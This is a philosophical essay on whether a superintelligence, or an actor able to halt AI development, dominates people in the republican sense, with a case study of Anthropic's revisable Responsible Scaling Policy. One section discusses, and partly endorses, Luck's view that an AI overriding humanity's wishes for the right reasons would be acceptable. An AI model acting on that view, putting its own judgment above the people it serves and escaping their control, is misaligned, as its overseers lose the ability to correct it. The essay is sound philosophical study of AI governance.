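A more modest AI might ask people what they want and then carry it out, as a civil servant would. Sparrow sees some merit in this. But he holds that a government leaves its citizens free only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that it has to justify itself to them and they can stop it if they aren't convinced, ultimately by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, so it would consult people only as long as it chose to.

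Finally, someone might guarantee that the AI would stay friendly forever. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he still thinks people would be unfree, because it would remain true that "if it wanted to 'eat' us, it could". Pettit calls this kind of unused power standby control.

Sparrow concludes that anyone who cares about freedom has a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. This conclusion is awkward for him because an actor strong enough to halt that research everywhere might become another master. He mentions bans under international law, like those on chemical and biological weapons, but someone would still have to enforce them.

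He also writes that there may be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pet, as long as they recognise the prospect as "threat rather than promise". He is mostly criticising people who would give up freedom for the great benefits a friendly AI might bring. The halting actor's supporters offer survival, which is a much better reason to accept a master.

### Would God dominate humanity?

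Luck uses air travel to explain why the best case matters so much. Most people board planes despite the small chance of a crash because they will probably arrive safely. But if the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they wouldn't need to know the odds of a crash to refuse to board. If friendly AI is like the hijacking, as Sparrow thinks, people can reject superintelligence without calculating the risk of a worse outcome.

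Luck tests the argument by putting God in the place of the AI. He assumes only that God is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as a friendly superintelligence. Even if this God has never intervened in the world and never will, he could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could resist or remove him. Each of Sparrow's reasons for thinking that the AI would dominate us then applies to God, so by the same argument we should not want God to exist. Luck expects this conclusion to trouble anyone who would like God to exist, including people who doubt that he does. To avoid it, they have to reject one of the premises.

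A republican can also accept the conclusion, and the Book of Job provides some support for it. God allows Satan to kill Job's children and destroy his property to test him. Job complains about his suffering, but also that his accuser is his judge and that there is no third party to decide between them. He can't fight God or escape him. God would have this power over Job even if he had never let anyone harm him.

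God's goodness doesn't answer this complaint, because people can benefit from an unjust relationship. A slaveholder who rescues an abandoned child may give her the best life she could have in a slave society, but he still owns her. Someone with goodwill may also act against a person's interests, as when a loving parent takes food from one hungry child to give it to another. An actor that cared about all of humanity might sacrifice the schoolteacher's interests for a greater good. If she couldn't understand its reasons, she couldn't predict when it would.

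Unlike God, the halting actor, whether a company or a state, is not omnipotent, so other people can at least try to control it. If God dominates humanity, there is no remedy, because nobody could control an omnipotent being.

### Enough freedom, but not too much

Luck himself suggests rejecting the first premise, at least if it means that we should want to be completely free. He compares two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps people create technologies that transform them, and they slowly become decadent. To protect their life of luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests when appropriate, and it prevents the attack.

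Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though its AI dominates humanity. We should therefore want to be optimally free, which means as free as we can be while something could still dominate us for the right reasons.

The example shows that humanity should not always get its way, but not that the AI should answer to nobody. Republicans have never thought that people must be free to destroy others. They could prefer a third future, in which the AI stops the attack but is under the control of a court that includes alien judges. Similarly, somebody may need the power to stop a reckless AI developer, but it doesn't follow that this power should be unchecked. Luck could reply that there may be no such court when the attack is about to begin, but that would be an argument for unchecked power only in an emergency.

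His other example is parents' power over their children. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, because removing every opportunity for parents to misuse their power with impunity would require society to sacrifice things that matter more to children, including adequate care and intimacy. But she thinks parents should have the least dominating arrangement that still lets them bring up their children well.

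Luck accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. He uses parents only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. The comparison could also count against the halting actor, since parents' power ends when their children grow up, and until then teachers, doctors and courts can intervene against mistreatment. On Gheaus's standard, the actor's supporters would have to show that no arrangement involving less domination could prevent the catastrophe.

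Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us. More importantly, if his argument about optimal freedom is right, a good will can make domination acceptable but doesn't remove it. The defender of the halting actor wanted to show that there would be no domination.

### Unwilling or unable

The defender has to argue that a sufficiently good will takes away the power to do harm. Pettit rejects this for nearly every kind of goodwill. His reason, quoted in Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), is that someone who thinks it wrong to interfere may still come to prefer interfering, through weakness of will or malice. He holds that only an external check can contain the domination, by removing or replacing the option of interfering or putting it "cognitively off the menu". Pettit makes an exception for inner obstacles that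 disable a person, as a phobia does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these obstacles to deep-seated neuroses.

Suppose a man could reach the schoolteacher's house only by crossing a high bridge. A paralysing fear of heights would keep him from getting to her, whatever he wanted to do there. But if all that stops him is his belief that burglary is wrong, he can cross as soon as he changes his mind.

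Sparrow seems to give two answers on whether people would be free under an AI that cannot want to harm them. He says that they would be unfree if the AI could harm them if it wanted to, but also that they would keep their freedom if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. An AI with such a design would meet both conditions, since it could never want to harm people but could harm them if it did.

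A better test is whether the obstacle would remain if the agent wanted to be rid of it. Phobias usually pass, because people can't end them just by deciding to. Moral convictions usually fail, because they no longer hold people back once those people change their minds. An external check passes, since a locked door stops a burglar whether or not he approves of it.

Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such an obstacle into a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a machine that could not have certain desires would count as an agent, or as truly intelligent. Making its motives unchangeable would also be dangerous, because its idea of human interests might come to differ from people's own, and nobody could correct it.

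Luck disputes the point about agency. He assumes his readers cannot form a genuine desire to torture an innocent child for fun, yet they are plainly agents. Sparrow might answer that a friendly AI would have to lack many more desires than this one. But Luck points out that a perfectly good God could not have any immoral desires, and people don't usually think this stops God from being an agent.

Luck seems to be right about agency. Given his example, a republican should probably also accept that some people's characters take away their power to do certain terrible things. Many people could not get rid of their horror at torturing a child by deciding to, any more than they could get rid of a phobia.

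This concession doesn't help the halting actor much, because horror stops people only from doing horrible things. The actor could interfere with the schoolteacher by delaying a permit, lowering a limit on computing or closing an account. These acts don't horrify people, and the actor could have a respectable reason for each. To remove domination, goodwill would have to make the actor unable to interfere arbitrarily in any way, including the ways that well-meaning people are most likely to think justified.

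### If convictions never count

Simpson objects that Pettit's rule is too strict, because it would mean nobody is free. He imagines a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", drawing water from a village well that the upper castes also use. The man could defend himself against one attacker but not against several. In one version, an angry Brahmin is looking for others to help attack him, and he is safe only because they refuse. In the other, all the villagers have come to reject the caste system, and he draws his water without thinking about danger.

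The villagers could still attack him together if their convictions changed. If those convictions don't count as protection, he is as unfree as before, and so is anyone else whose neighbors could combine against them. Simpson concludes that freedom must depend partly on civic virtue, as republicans traditionally believed.

Lovett and Pettit's reply, *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), distinguishes groups by how well they can act together. A corporation is a group agent, because its procedures for forming common judgements and pursuing common purposes give it an enduring will. People who join a consumer boycott are only a team that comes together for a limited purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual republican view is that people who have no reason to expect others to join an attack are a merely possible team, and nobody has to take them into account. The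 encyclopedia contrasts them with the diners in an expensive restaurant who would all help to throw out a homeless man. He can't ignore the diners, because each of them can count on the others.

Whichever side is right about the village, the halting actor already has staff, procedures and a system built to stop people, unlike a merely possible team. Simpson's argument does show that republicans can't do without good character altogether, because any check on the actor needs people willing to operate it. But if the schoolteacher relies on a court, the police and the public, all of them have to fail before the actor can do as it likes with her, whereas if she relies on the actor's conscience, only that has to fail.

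### Critics who think that power must be used

One can also defend the halting actor by denying that unused power dominates anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions of this view and the republican replies to them.

Kramer points to the gentle giant, who could overpower everybody around him but never would. It sounds absurd to say that he dominates his neighbours, or that the state should make him weaker. Republicans can reply, as they do about ordinary neighbours, that the law would punish him for hurting anyone. The charge of domination would sound less absurd if he lived with one other person on an island without police.

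The philosopher Marilyn Friedman gives the example of a carer who could infect a patient's wound instead of cleaning it, but would never consider it. She suggests that only actual or attempted arbitrary interference is domination. Victoria Costa objects that some women avoid interference from men by flattering them or staying out of their way. On Friedman's definition, these women would not be dominated, even though they have to arrange their lives around the danger.

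Eva Kittay, who writes about care and dependency, also thinks that unequal power is domination only when someone abuses it, by violating moral standards or harming the dependent person's interests. Republicans accept caring relationships but want laws that deter abuse. Pettit accepts that without any laws, even loving parents would dominate their children.

Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but is known to attack only Black children. He doesn't seem to dominate the white children. Republicans can reply, as they do to Shapiro's example of Senator McCarthy, that the white children are in the bully's power too, though they have less to fear.

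These critics would disagree with each other about the halting actor. Friedman could say it dominates the developers, because it has interfered with them and nobody controlled its decision. Kittay could deny even this if stopping them was morally right and also good for them. Both would say it doesn't dominate the schoolteacher. They would have to say the same if it had complete power over everything she did, as long as it never used that power against her. But unlike a carer's patients, who can call the police, she has nobody to call for help.

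Gädeke (2019), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, argues that the idea of a mere capacity to interfere is ambiguous, and that it either covers far too much or becomes a view about interference. Her objection has some force against a theory that would count every mugger and every giant as a dominator, but less here, because the actor's power is organised and lasting, and nobody punishes its use.

Character still matters. The political theorist Melvin Rogers has studied nineteenth-century Black American republicans, such as David Walker and Maria Stewart. They wanted legal protection from white Americans' power, but also wanted white Americans to stop thinking of them as inferior. Rogers argues that external checks were necessary but could not repair this denial of their worth. By the same reasoning, people subject to a halting actor's power might want its goodwill as well as a check on that power,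 but would be unwise to accept goodwill instead of a check.

### From a superintelligence to an organisation

The defender's case is weaker for a human organisation than for a superintelligence, which might keep the same motives for centuries. An organisation's leaders change, and a founder who could not bring herself to abuse the power may be succeeded by someone who can. Lovett and Pettit say that a corporation has an enduring will, but this will comes from its procedures and purposes, not from its founders' consciences. The organisation as a whole can't have a phobia, and its next leaders may revoke any policy against misusing its power.

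Organisations also contain factions. Simpson imagines three masters, any two of whom could overpower a slave. One is ready to attack, but the other two refuse. The slave then depends on both of them, since the attack will succeed if either joins in. Similarly, if three directors control the halting actor by majority vote, it can turn from good to bad when one director is replaced, even if no director changes their mind.

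Someone may also steal control of the system. A superintelligence with a good will would keep that will no matter who seized it, but a tool does what its user wants. If the organisation's system obeys whoever has the right passwords, the leaders' good intentions do not protect against a thief, a rebellious employee or an army that seizes the building.

Finally, outsiders can't see the leaders' intentions, and good behaviour is weak evidence of them. Suppose, for illustration, that people think there is a 90% chance that the leaders are sincere and a 10% chance that they are only pretending to be until nobody can oppose them. If impostors would behave perfectly until then, no amount of good conduct would change the estimate, because sincere leaders would act the same way. Even if impostors had a 5% chance of giving themselves away each year, ten clean years would raise the estimate only to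 about 94%.

The defender's case is stronger for an organisation than for a superintelligence, which Sparrow assumes nobody could overthrow, because an organisation needs staff, electricity and money that people can withhold. The organisation would no longer be vulnerable in this way if its AI could do its employees' work and protect its supplies.

With these changes, Sparrow's argument can be restated for the halting actor and the schoolteacher:

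1. The actor can interfere in some of her basic liberties. *Disputed:* this may be false if its only tool is a switch that stops very large training runs.
2. Nobody outside the actor can prevent this interference or make the actor pay for it. *Disputed:* this is true of the discretionary actor as described, but a real organisation might depend on people who could refuse to cooperate.
3. Goodwill does not take away a power unless it disables whoever has it. *Disputed:* Simpson thinks that people's moral convictions can help to make others free.
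4. The actor's goodwill does not disable it. *Not disputed by any of these critics,* and hard to deny of an organisation whose leaders change.
5. Anyone with such a power over her basic liberties dominates her, even without using it. *Disputed:* Friedman and Kittay reject this, and Shapiro's bully is meant as a counterexample.
6. Therefore, the actor dominates her.
7. She should never want anything to dominate her. *Disputed:* Luck rejects this, and Sparrow allows that there may be exceptions.
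8. Therefore, she should not want the actor to exist.

The seventh premise is the easiest to reject, because it contains the word "never". Someone drowning at sea has good reason to board a ship even if its captain answers to nobody. The schoolteacher could likewise accept that the actor dominates her and still prefer domination to extinction. She would then have strong reason to want the second premise to become false as soon as possible.

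## Three accounts of arbitrary power, tested on an actor that binds itself

The schoolteacher in Lagos would like someone outside the halting actor to be able to stop it. The actor could instead offer a smaller concession and bind itself. It could publish rules for using its power and promise to keep them, or hand the power to a mechanism that even it cannot change. Whether either step would end her domination depends on what makes a power arbitrary, and republicans disagree about that.

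The three accounts agree that power can be arbitrary even when it is predictable, since a slave gains no freedom by learning to predict his master. Power can also leave room for judgement without being arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to which Congress has delegated decisions in pursuit of certain policy goals. This doesn't make Americans less free, as long as the bank is held accountable for keeping to those goals and using only the means that Congress allows.

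### Rules, control and interests

Arnold and Harris (2017), in *What is arbitrary power?*, compare three accounts:

- For Lovett, a power is arbitrary unless effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it, and these are common knowledge among everyone concerned.
- For Pettit in his later work, a power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it, directly or indirectly.
- For Arnold and Harris themselves, a power is arbitrary unless something forces it to track the interests of the people subject to it. They find this account in Pettit's early work and think that he was right the first time.

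A head teacher who can expel any pupil he likes has arbitrary power on all three accounts. Lovett would want a rulebook that everybody knows and the head can't ignore. Pettit would want the pupils, or their parents, to share control over expulsions. Arnold and Harris would want a check, such as an appeal panel, that blocks any expulsion that disregards the pupils' interests. A school could have any one of these remedies without the other two.

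On all three accounts, the head's power is still arbitrary if he merely happens to be fair. The rules must constrain him "reliably", which for Lovett means that they would still hold if circumstances changed in many ways. Arnold and Harris use the word "forced".

### Apartheid by the book

Lovett (2012), in *What counts as arbitrary power?*, argues for understanding arbitrariness procedurally rather than substantively. Whether power is arbitrary depends on whether rules bind it, not on whether the rules are good. This view has some appeal. Suppose the members of a privileged group can do as they like to everyone else. A new code then lists their privileges exactly, and impartial courts punish any member who exceeds them. The others still have fewer rights, but a member who dislikes one of them can now do to her only what the code permits, and she can plan her life around the code. It seems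 natural to call her gain a reduction in domination.

Now suppose the code is apartheid. It dictates by race where people may live and what work they may do, and officials apply it exactly as written. If reliable rules are enough to remove domination, this regime doesn't dominate the people it oppresses. Arnold and Harris make a similar objection with the rule "expel minority students". A head teacher who follows it strictly isn't using his own discretion, so Lovett has to accept that the rule removes domination. They expect him to reply that non-domination is only one value among several, and that the rule is unfair by some other standard. But most republicans treat non-domination as the core of justice, so calling this rule non-dominating gives it high praise that it doesn't deserve.

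Lovett could give a better reply, at least in ordinary cases, which is that somebody wrote the code and can rewrite it. If a white legislature can change the law whenever it likes, everyone else is subject to its arbitrary power, however strictly officials follow the present text. The apartheid objection therefore has its full force only when nobody can amend the code. Real legislatures can almost always amend their laws, but the locked-in actor could not change its code.

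### One voter in fifty million

The best case for Pettit's account comes from *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019), where he imagines a committee that governs a state and always decides on grounds that every citizen accepts as relevant. Some citizens dislike the results, but none can complain about the reasons. Pettit holds that the committee still dominates them because nothing forces it to decide this way. It would stop dominating them only if they had equal access to a system that forced it to do so.

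The obvious difficulty is that no single citizen controls a state. Andrea controls what Bob does with her key because he follows her instructions, but one voter among fifty million can't instruct a government, and if her side loses, the government may do what she voted against. Pettit accepts that a voter can't control a state the way she could control a friend who looks after her passport. He replies that she can reasonably ask only for an equal share of control, since a larger share would give her the kind of power over her fellow citizens that she doesn't want the state to have over her.

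That is a good answer to someone who wants more than her share, but a less good one to someone whose equal share doesn't protect her. Arnold and Harris object that if having a vote is enough, the account amounts to fair procedure, and a fair procedure can still produce laws that dominate people. They also doubt that the control in some of Pettit's examples is as firm as he needs. In these examples, a neighbour returns the key to a drinks cabinet because he values the friendship, and a government listens to its citizens because it fears a revolt. That control could fail if the neighbour stopped caring about the friendship, or if the government decided that its citizens were too timid to rebel.

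### Whose interests, and who ranks them

Arnold and Harris's own account does well where people have no vote but are well protected. Suppose a woman moves to Sweden, where she has no say in the laws, but the laws track her interests and forbid officials to interfere with her arbitrarily. A defender of Pettit might say that she now relies on the kindness of Swedish politicians. Arnold and Harris deny this, because the law protects her whether or not the politicians feel kind. They mention the political theorist Patchen Markell, who thinks Pettit's emphasis on control conflates two wrongs, domination and usurpation. On this view, her exclusion from Swedish politics may wrong her without anyone dominating her.

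It isn't clear how secure she is, though, because Swedish politicians could amend the laws and she could do nothing about it. If her protection has to survive parliament changing its mind, something must force parliament to keep tracking her interests, most likely voters or judges whom somebody controls.

The more familiar complaint is that the account makes domination depend on a theory of the good. If a power is non-arbitrary only when it serves people's interests, nobody can tell whether they are free without first knowing what is good for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any moralised definition of arbitrariness has this problem. It adds that Pettit never held such a definition, although some early passages may have suggested it, so republicans disagree even about which parts of his original account were right.

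The halting actor faces this problem in practice. The schoolteacher has an interest in not dying in a catastrophe, but she may also have an interest in a medicine that only a forbidden AI system could discover. If the actor were forced to track the first interest at the expense of the second, whether it dominated her would depend on which interest matters more, so whoever ranks them would decide on her behalf whether she is dominated.

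### The four actors

A "yes" in this table means that, on the account in question, the actor's power is not arbitrary.

| | Do known rules reliably constrain it? | Do the people subject to it control it? | Does anything force it to track their interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary actor | No | No | No |
| Promising actor | No, though a promise may slow it down | No | No |
| Locked-in actor | Yes, if people know the rules and the rules always hold | No, but perhaps nobody else does either | Only while the mechanism still fits their interests |
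| Checked actor | Only if those who must consent follow known rules | Only if those who must consent answer to the people affected | Only if something forces those who must consent to consider everyone |

The discretionary actor fails every test, including the third, because nothing made it track people's interests as well as it has.

The checked actor does not automatically pass any of the tests. Suppose that three governments have to agree before the actor closes a project. This protects the schoolteacher from the actor's whims unless the governments share them. But if each government can agree or refuse for any reason, no rule constrains the decision, and Lovett would still have to call the power arbitrary, though it is harder to use. If none of the three governs Nigeria, the schoolteacher has no share in controlling the power. And if all three would gain from something that harms her,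 nothing forces them to take her into account.

### A promise that its author can change

The promising actor is a harder case than the table suggests, because it does have rules. Everybody may know them, and its staff may have followed them for fifty years, but the actor can still repeal them. Writing about kings in *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes argued that anyone who can bind himself can also release himself, so he was never really bound.

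Pettit similarly distinguishes limits that a constitution forces on public officials from ideals that officials merely ought to live up to. Only the forced limits guard citizens against domination. The verdict is slightly closer on Lovett's account, because a promise can have some effect without an outside enforcer. If the actor's rules require a year's notice for any change, and its engineers would refuse an order to ignore this, the schoolteacher has a year in which the old rules restrain the actor, but after that it can do what it wants.

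A defender could object that states also write their own rules. Parliaments can repeal their own statutes and most constitutions include amendment procedures, yet republicans don't conclude that every constitutional state dominates its citizens. Pettit thinks the rule of law probably requires dividing the state into centres of power that check one another, with at least an independent judiciary. The halting actor could likewise set up its own court, but if its leaders can dismiss the judges, the court binds them no more than their promise does. If the leaders can't dismiss them, the actor needs the consent of people it doesn't control, and its power is no longer unchecked.

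Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a real example of rules that their author can revise. It is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's AI systems. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In its record of changes, Anthropic describes the 2024 edition as maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

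Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops that unconditional commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. The new version therefore separates the company's own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever others do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

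Some promises to delay remain. Anthropic says that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and it has not yet matched their precautions. In both cases, Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold.

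The policy also sets out how it can be changed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose an amendment. The board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Competitors, governments and the public have no vote. By 26 May 2026, Anthropic had published three further versions.

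People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving the personal views of someone at the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The post concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast". Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, which worked because he couldn't untie himself and the sailors had orders to ignore his pleas. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing safety commitments by any AI company.

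The defence is that Anthropic broke no promise because it was always entitled to drop the pledge. For a republican, this is as damaging as the accusation, because if it is true, the pledge never took the decision away from Anthropic.

This is only one case, and it concerns Anthropic's power over its own models, not a power to stop anyone else's. The halting actor couldn't give Anthropic's reason, because it has no competitors to worry about. But it holds its power in order to prevent a catastrophe, so whenever a rule seemed to stand in the way, its leaders could sincerely argue that keeping the rule was reckless. Anthropic also cited safety, arguing that its old promise could have made the world less safe.

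In the same document, Anthropic says the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whether each one's case for safety is adequate.

### A mechanism that nobody can alter

The actor might try to meet the objection by giving up its ability to change its mind. It could, for example, build a switch into every AI chip in the world, set and publish limits on what the chips may do, and then destroy the only means of changing those limits.

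This is the actor that does best on Lovett's account. If everyone knows the limits and the switch always enforces them, the power is not arbitrary. But the published limits could include a rule that no chip in Africa may run an advanced AI system. This time Lovett can't reply that a legislature might change the rule, because nobody can change it. He would have to tell the schoolteacher that the rule is unjust but that she is not dominated, and he would have to tell the expelled students the same.

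Fair rules could make life miserable too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical community in which commonly known, non-arbitrary rules regulate every detail of life. Its members are free from arbitrary power but have almost no choices, and most people wouldn't want to join them. A locked mechanism with enough rules would produce such a community.

The requirement of common knowledge also rules out some mechanisms an AI company might want to build. If the lock is a neural network whose verdicts even its makers can't predict, nobody knows the rules. Publishing its goal as "prevent catastrophic AI" would hardly help, since a mathematician couldn't tell from those words whether her next paper was permitted.

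A mechanism that tracks people's interests when its designers lock it may stop tracking them later. Suppose again that a lethal system takes 100,000 chips today and that the designers expect the number to halve every year. They build in a limit that falls on the same schedule, to about 100 chips after ten years. If the number of chips needed really falls by two-thirds a year, a lethal system will take only two chips by then, and the mechanism will not stop it. If progress stops after five years, a lethal system will still take about 3,000 chips, and the mechanism will be forbidding hundreds of harmless projects. Pettit dismisses the idea of government by a well-designed robot partly because, he argues, no robot could keep the law up to date with changes in technology, in culture and in people's own sense of their interests.

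### Can a mechanism be a master?

The locked-in actor is the most puzzling of the four on Pettit's account. The mechanism's power looks arbitrary by his test because the people subject to it don't control it. But he defines domination as subjection to an agent who can interfere at will, and such an agent is hard to identify here.

On Pettit's account, the mechanism can't dominate anyone. He counts even a household robot that puts the furniture back in place every evening as an agent, because it acts on what it detects to achieve a purpose. But to dominate someone, an agent has to know what a choice is, identify the options she has, and be able to decide whether to interfere with them. A switch in a chip can't do any of this. The staff who maintain it don't dominate anyone either if they have no say in what it does. Pettit compares officials in this position to judges who have no choice but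 to impose a certain sentence. He thinks a state can dominate people even when none of its officials does, because the state as a whole can still decide whether to interfere, but the locked-in actor no longer has that ability.

Some philosophers would say that it is a mistake to look for an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses in which algorithms have replaced human managers. The algorithms assign work and set targets, then cut the hours of workers who miss the targets, or even dismiss them. Workers typically cannot contest any of this. Some readers of Marx describe markets similarly, arguing that a producer must make whatever is most profitable, regardless of what she thinks is worth making, or a competitor will drive her out of business. Such a system can feel very much like a master to its victims.

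Republicans usually reply that systems are a source of the power people use to dominate one another. This is convincing for the warehouse, whose owners could presumably change the algorithm or switch it off. It doesn't work for the locked mechanism, which nobody can change or switch off. In that case, republicans have to say either that nobody dominates the schoolteacher or that something other than an agent can dominate people.

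Pettit's definition seems to imply that nobody dominates her, because nobody's change of mind would affect her any longer. She can still complain that the mechanism closes options to her, and perhaps that it does so senselessly. Those are serious complaints, but they are closer to complaints about an obstacle than about a master.

But this escape from domination works only if the mechanism is simple, and a simple mechanism will eventually miss a dangerous project. Developers will look for methods that the rules don't mention. To keep up, the mechanism would have to understand what they were doing, work out what they might do next, and decide whether to stop them. A machine that could do this would have the abilities that Pettit requires of a dominating agent. The actor would then have passed its power to a machine, and the schoolteacher would be back under the kind of AI that Sparrow describes.

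### The day of the lock

Even a simple mechanism has designers, who could have chosen any limits they liked before they locked it. They could have banned the largest training runs, or all computing in Africa, and nobody could have stopped them. They therefore dominated everyone whose basic liberties the limits might have affected, even if they chose the best limits possible. Once they locked the mechanism, they had no more power over it than the schoolteacher did.

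Their choice is harder to assess for people born later. Pettit writes that unless people can later question a robot government and decide whether to keep it, they will be subject to the will of whoever introduced it. But the designers will eventually die, and the dead can't interfere at will with anyone. If domination requires an agent who could interfere now, the schoolteacher's granddaughter is not dominated.

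The granddaughter may still be a victim of domination that happened before her birth. Someone who buries a bomb with a hundred-year timer wrongs the people it kills, even though none of them was alive when he set it. Similarly, the designers decided at their own discretion which options she would have, and no one could make them consider her. This fits Pettit's remark without requiring that the dead be anyone's master. It also means that the designers' domination was brief but its effects were permanent, so measuring it by how long they held the power would badly understate it.

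A defender might hope that the mechanism would become acceptable with age. Pettit says that nobody dominates people by making them live under one state or another, because the division of the world into states is an irreversible legacy of history that nobody now imposes. In two hundred years, people might see the chip limits the same way. But the system of states developed over centuries without any one person or group designing it, whereas particular people would have set the chip limits on a particular day, knowing that nobody could undo them.

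The designers could also hold a worldwide vote before locking the mechanism. This would be an improvement, because everyone alive would share in the choice. But people not yet born would have no say, and the vote might not be enough even for those who voted in favour. Pettit recalls that a foreigner in ancient Rome could agree to become a slave in return for a benefit such as living in the city, but he was still a slave after he agreed.

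Later generations have control only if they can reopen the question. It would then be possible to change the mechanism, and somebody would have to hold the means of doing so. If only the actor held them, the actor could again offer the schoolteacher only a promise.

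## Domination compared with subordination and low status

The schoolteacher in Lagos might object that some people now stand above her, rather than that someone could interfere with her. The two usually go together, since a slave is both in his master's power and beneath him in rank, but with the halting actor either could exist without the other. A machine that nobody directs could have power over her without any person outranking her, and the actor's leaders could outrank her without having any power over her.

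In *The Pecking Order*, Niko Kolodny (2023) argues that rank is what matters, and that many familiar political ideas, including the case for democracy and the objection to paternalism, rest on a claim not to be anyone's inferior. *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025) describes domination as an "unstable amalgam" of concerns about protection from invasion and about social hierarchy, which would mean that republicans use one term for two different complaints.

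### How subordination differs from domination

In Pettit's comparison, subordination covers more kinds of inequality than domination, because being in someone's power is only one way to be their inferior. A person can also have less power than someone else over third parties, or get less respect for no good reason. Suppose the actor's leaders can do nothing to the schoolteacher, but Nigerian ministers do what the leaders ask and ignore her letters. On Pettit's view the leaders don't dominate her, though on Kolodny's she may still be their inferior. The leaders may deserve some of the respect they receive if they prevented a catastrophe, but their successors would inherit it without having earned it.

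Subordination also depends on what the people involved do or feel, whereas someone can dominate a person who never finds out. Kolodny imagines a powerful man called Hyman and a weaker one called Loman. Hyman's power subordinates Loman if Hyman uses it, or if he endorses it, for example by accepting gifts meant to placate him. It also subordinates Loman if Loman submits, which includes fearing Hyman or feeling grateful for his restraint. If the schoolteacher has never heard of the actor, its leaders do not subordinate her, though the actor may dominate her.

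Finally, only a natural person can subordinate another. Kolodny thinks it is "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body.

Neither theory objects to every inequality of power. Pettit objects most strongly to power over people's basic liberties, and Kolodny to hierarchies that are "untempered". A hierarchy is tempered if it is brief, easy to escape or limited in what the superior can demand. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, gives the example of flight attendants, whose authority over passengers is confined to a particular time and place. The halting actor's power is neither brief nor easy to escape. But a switch that stops only very large training runs would at least limit what the actor could demand, so both Kolodny and Pettit could object to it less.

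### Leaders and machines

If Kolodny is right that only natural persons can subordinate others, a company or state that could stop all rival AI development would not itself subordinate anyone, but its leaders might. According to Pettit, Kolodny says that the state "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". The same is true of a company, so the restriction makes little difference while people are in charge.

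If the leaders hand their power to an AI system that nobody can direct, everyone would be subject to the system, including the former leaders, and no person would rank above anyone else because of it. Kolodny's theory therefore seems to imply that Sparrow's friendly superintelligence would not subordinate humanity, and that a committee could end the hierarchy it had created by replacing itself with such a system.

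But Kolodny's reason for excluding collectives may not apply to such a machine. A committee is hard to place in a pecking order, but people could talk to a single AI system, thank it and try to please it. Kolodny traces the dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals. This origin could be a reason to count only natural persons as superiors, but it could also explain why people would feel inferior to a machine that behaved like a superior.

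He allows that people might have a complaint about the machine. He calls their condition subjection to "alien power" and accepts that it may be objectionable, though he finds inferiority more clearly so. He also doubts that anyone can cure subjection to the state's alien power, because the state's commands would somehow have to become commands that each citizen gives herself. Inferiority seems to him easier to cure, since a power can remain alien without belonging to a superior.

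Kolodny also recognises claims against invasion and claims to have one's situation improved. But suppose the machine invades nobody's body or property and makes everyone's life better. The schoolteacher's only remaining complaint would then be about alien power, which is the same as the republican complaint. So when the halting actor is a machine, Kolodny's theory can only treat domination as less important, not replace it.

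Pettit agrees that citizens can't each turn the state's commands into their own, because they disagree about what it should do, but he argues that they can constrain it together. Kolodny replies that whoever can check the state would then dominate everyone else, since they could let the state attack anyone they liked just by lifting the check. Pettit answers that people who act together under fixed plans can do only what the plans provide for. For example, drivers who jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road don't thereby have a joint plan for attacking cyclists.

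Pettit's answer works better for a large public than for a small panel. If an actor needs the consent of three governments, their representatives can meet, discuss a new situation and agree to let the actor do as it likes. Pettit distinguishes groups that can make new plans from groups that can only carry out existing ones, and the panel can make new plans. Kolodny's objection therefore still applies to the panel, unless someone can check it too.

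### Can the powerful give up their rank?

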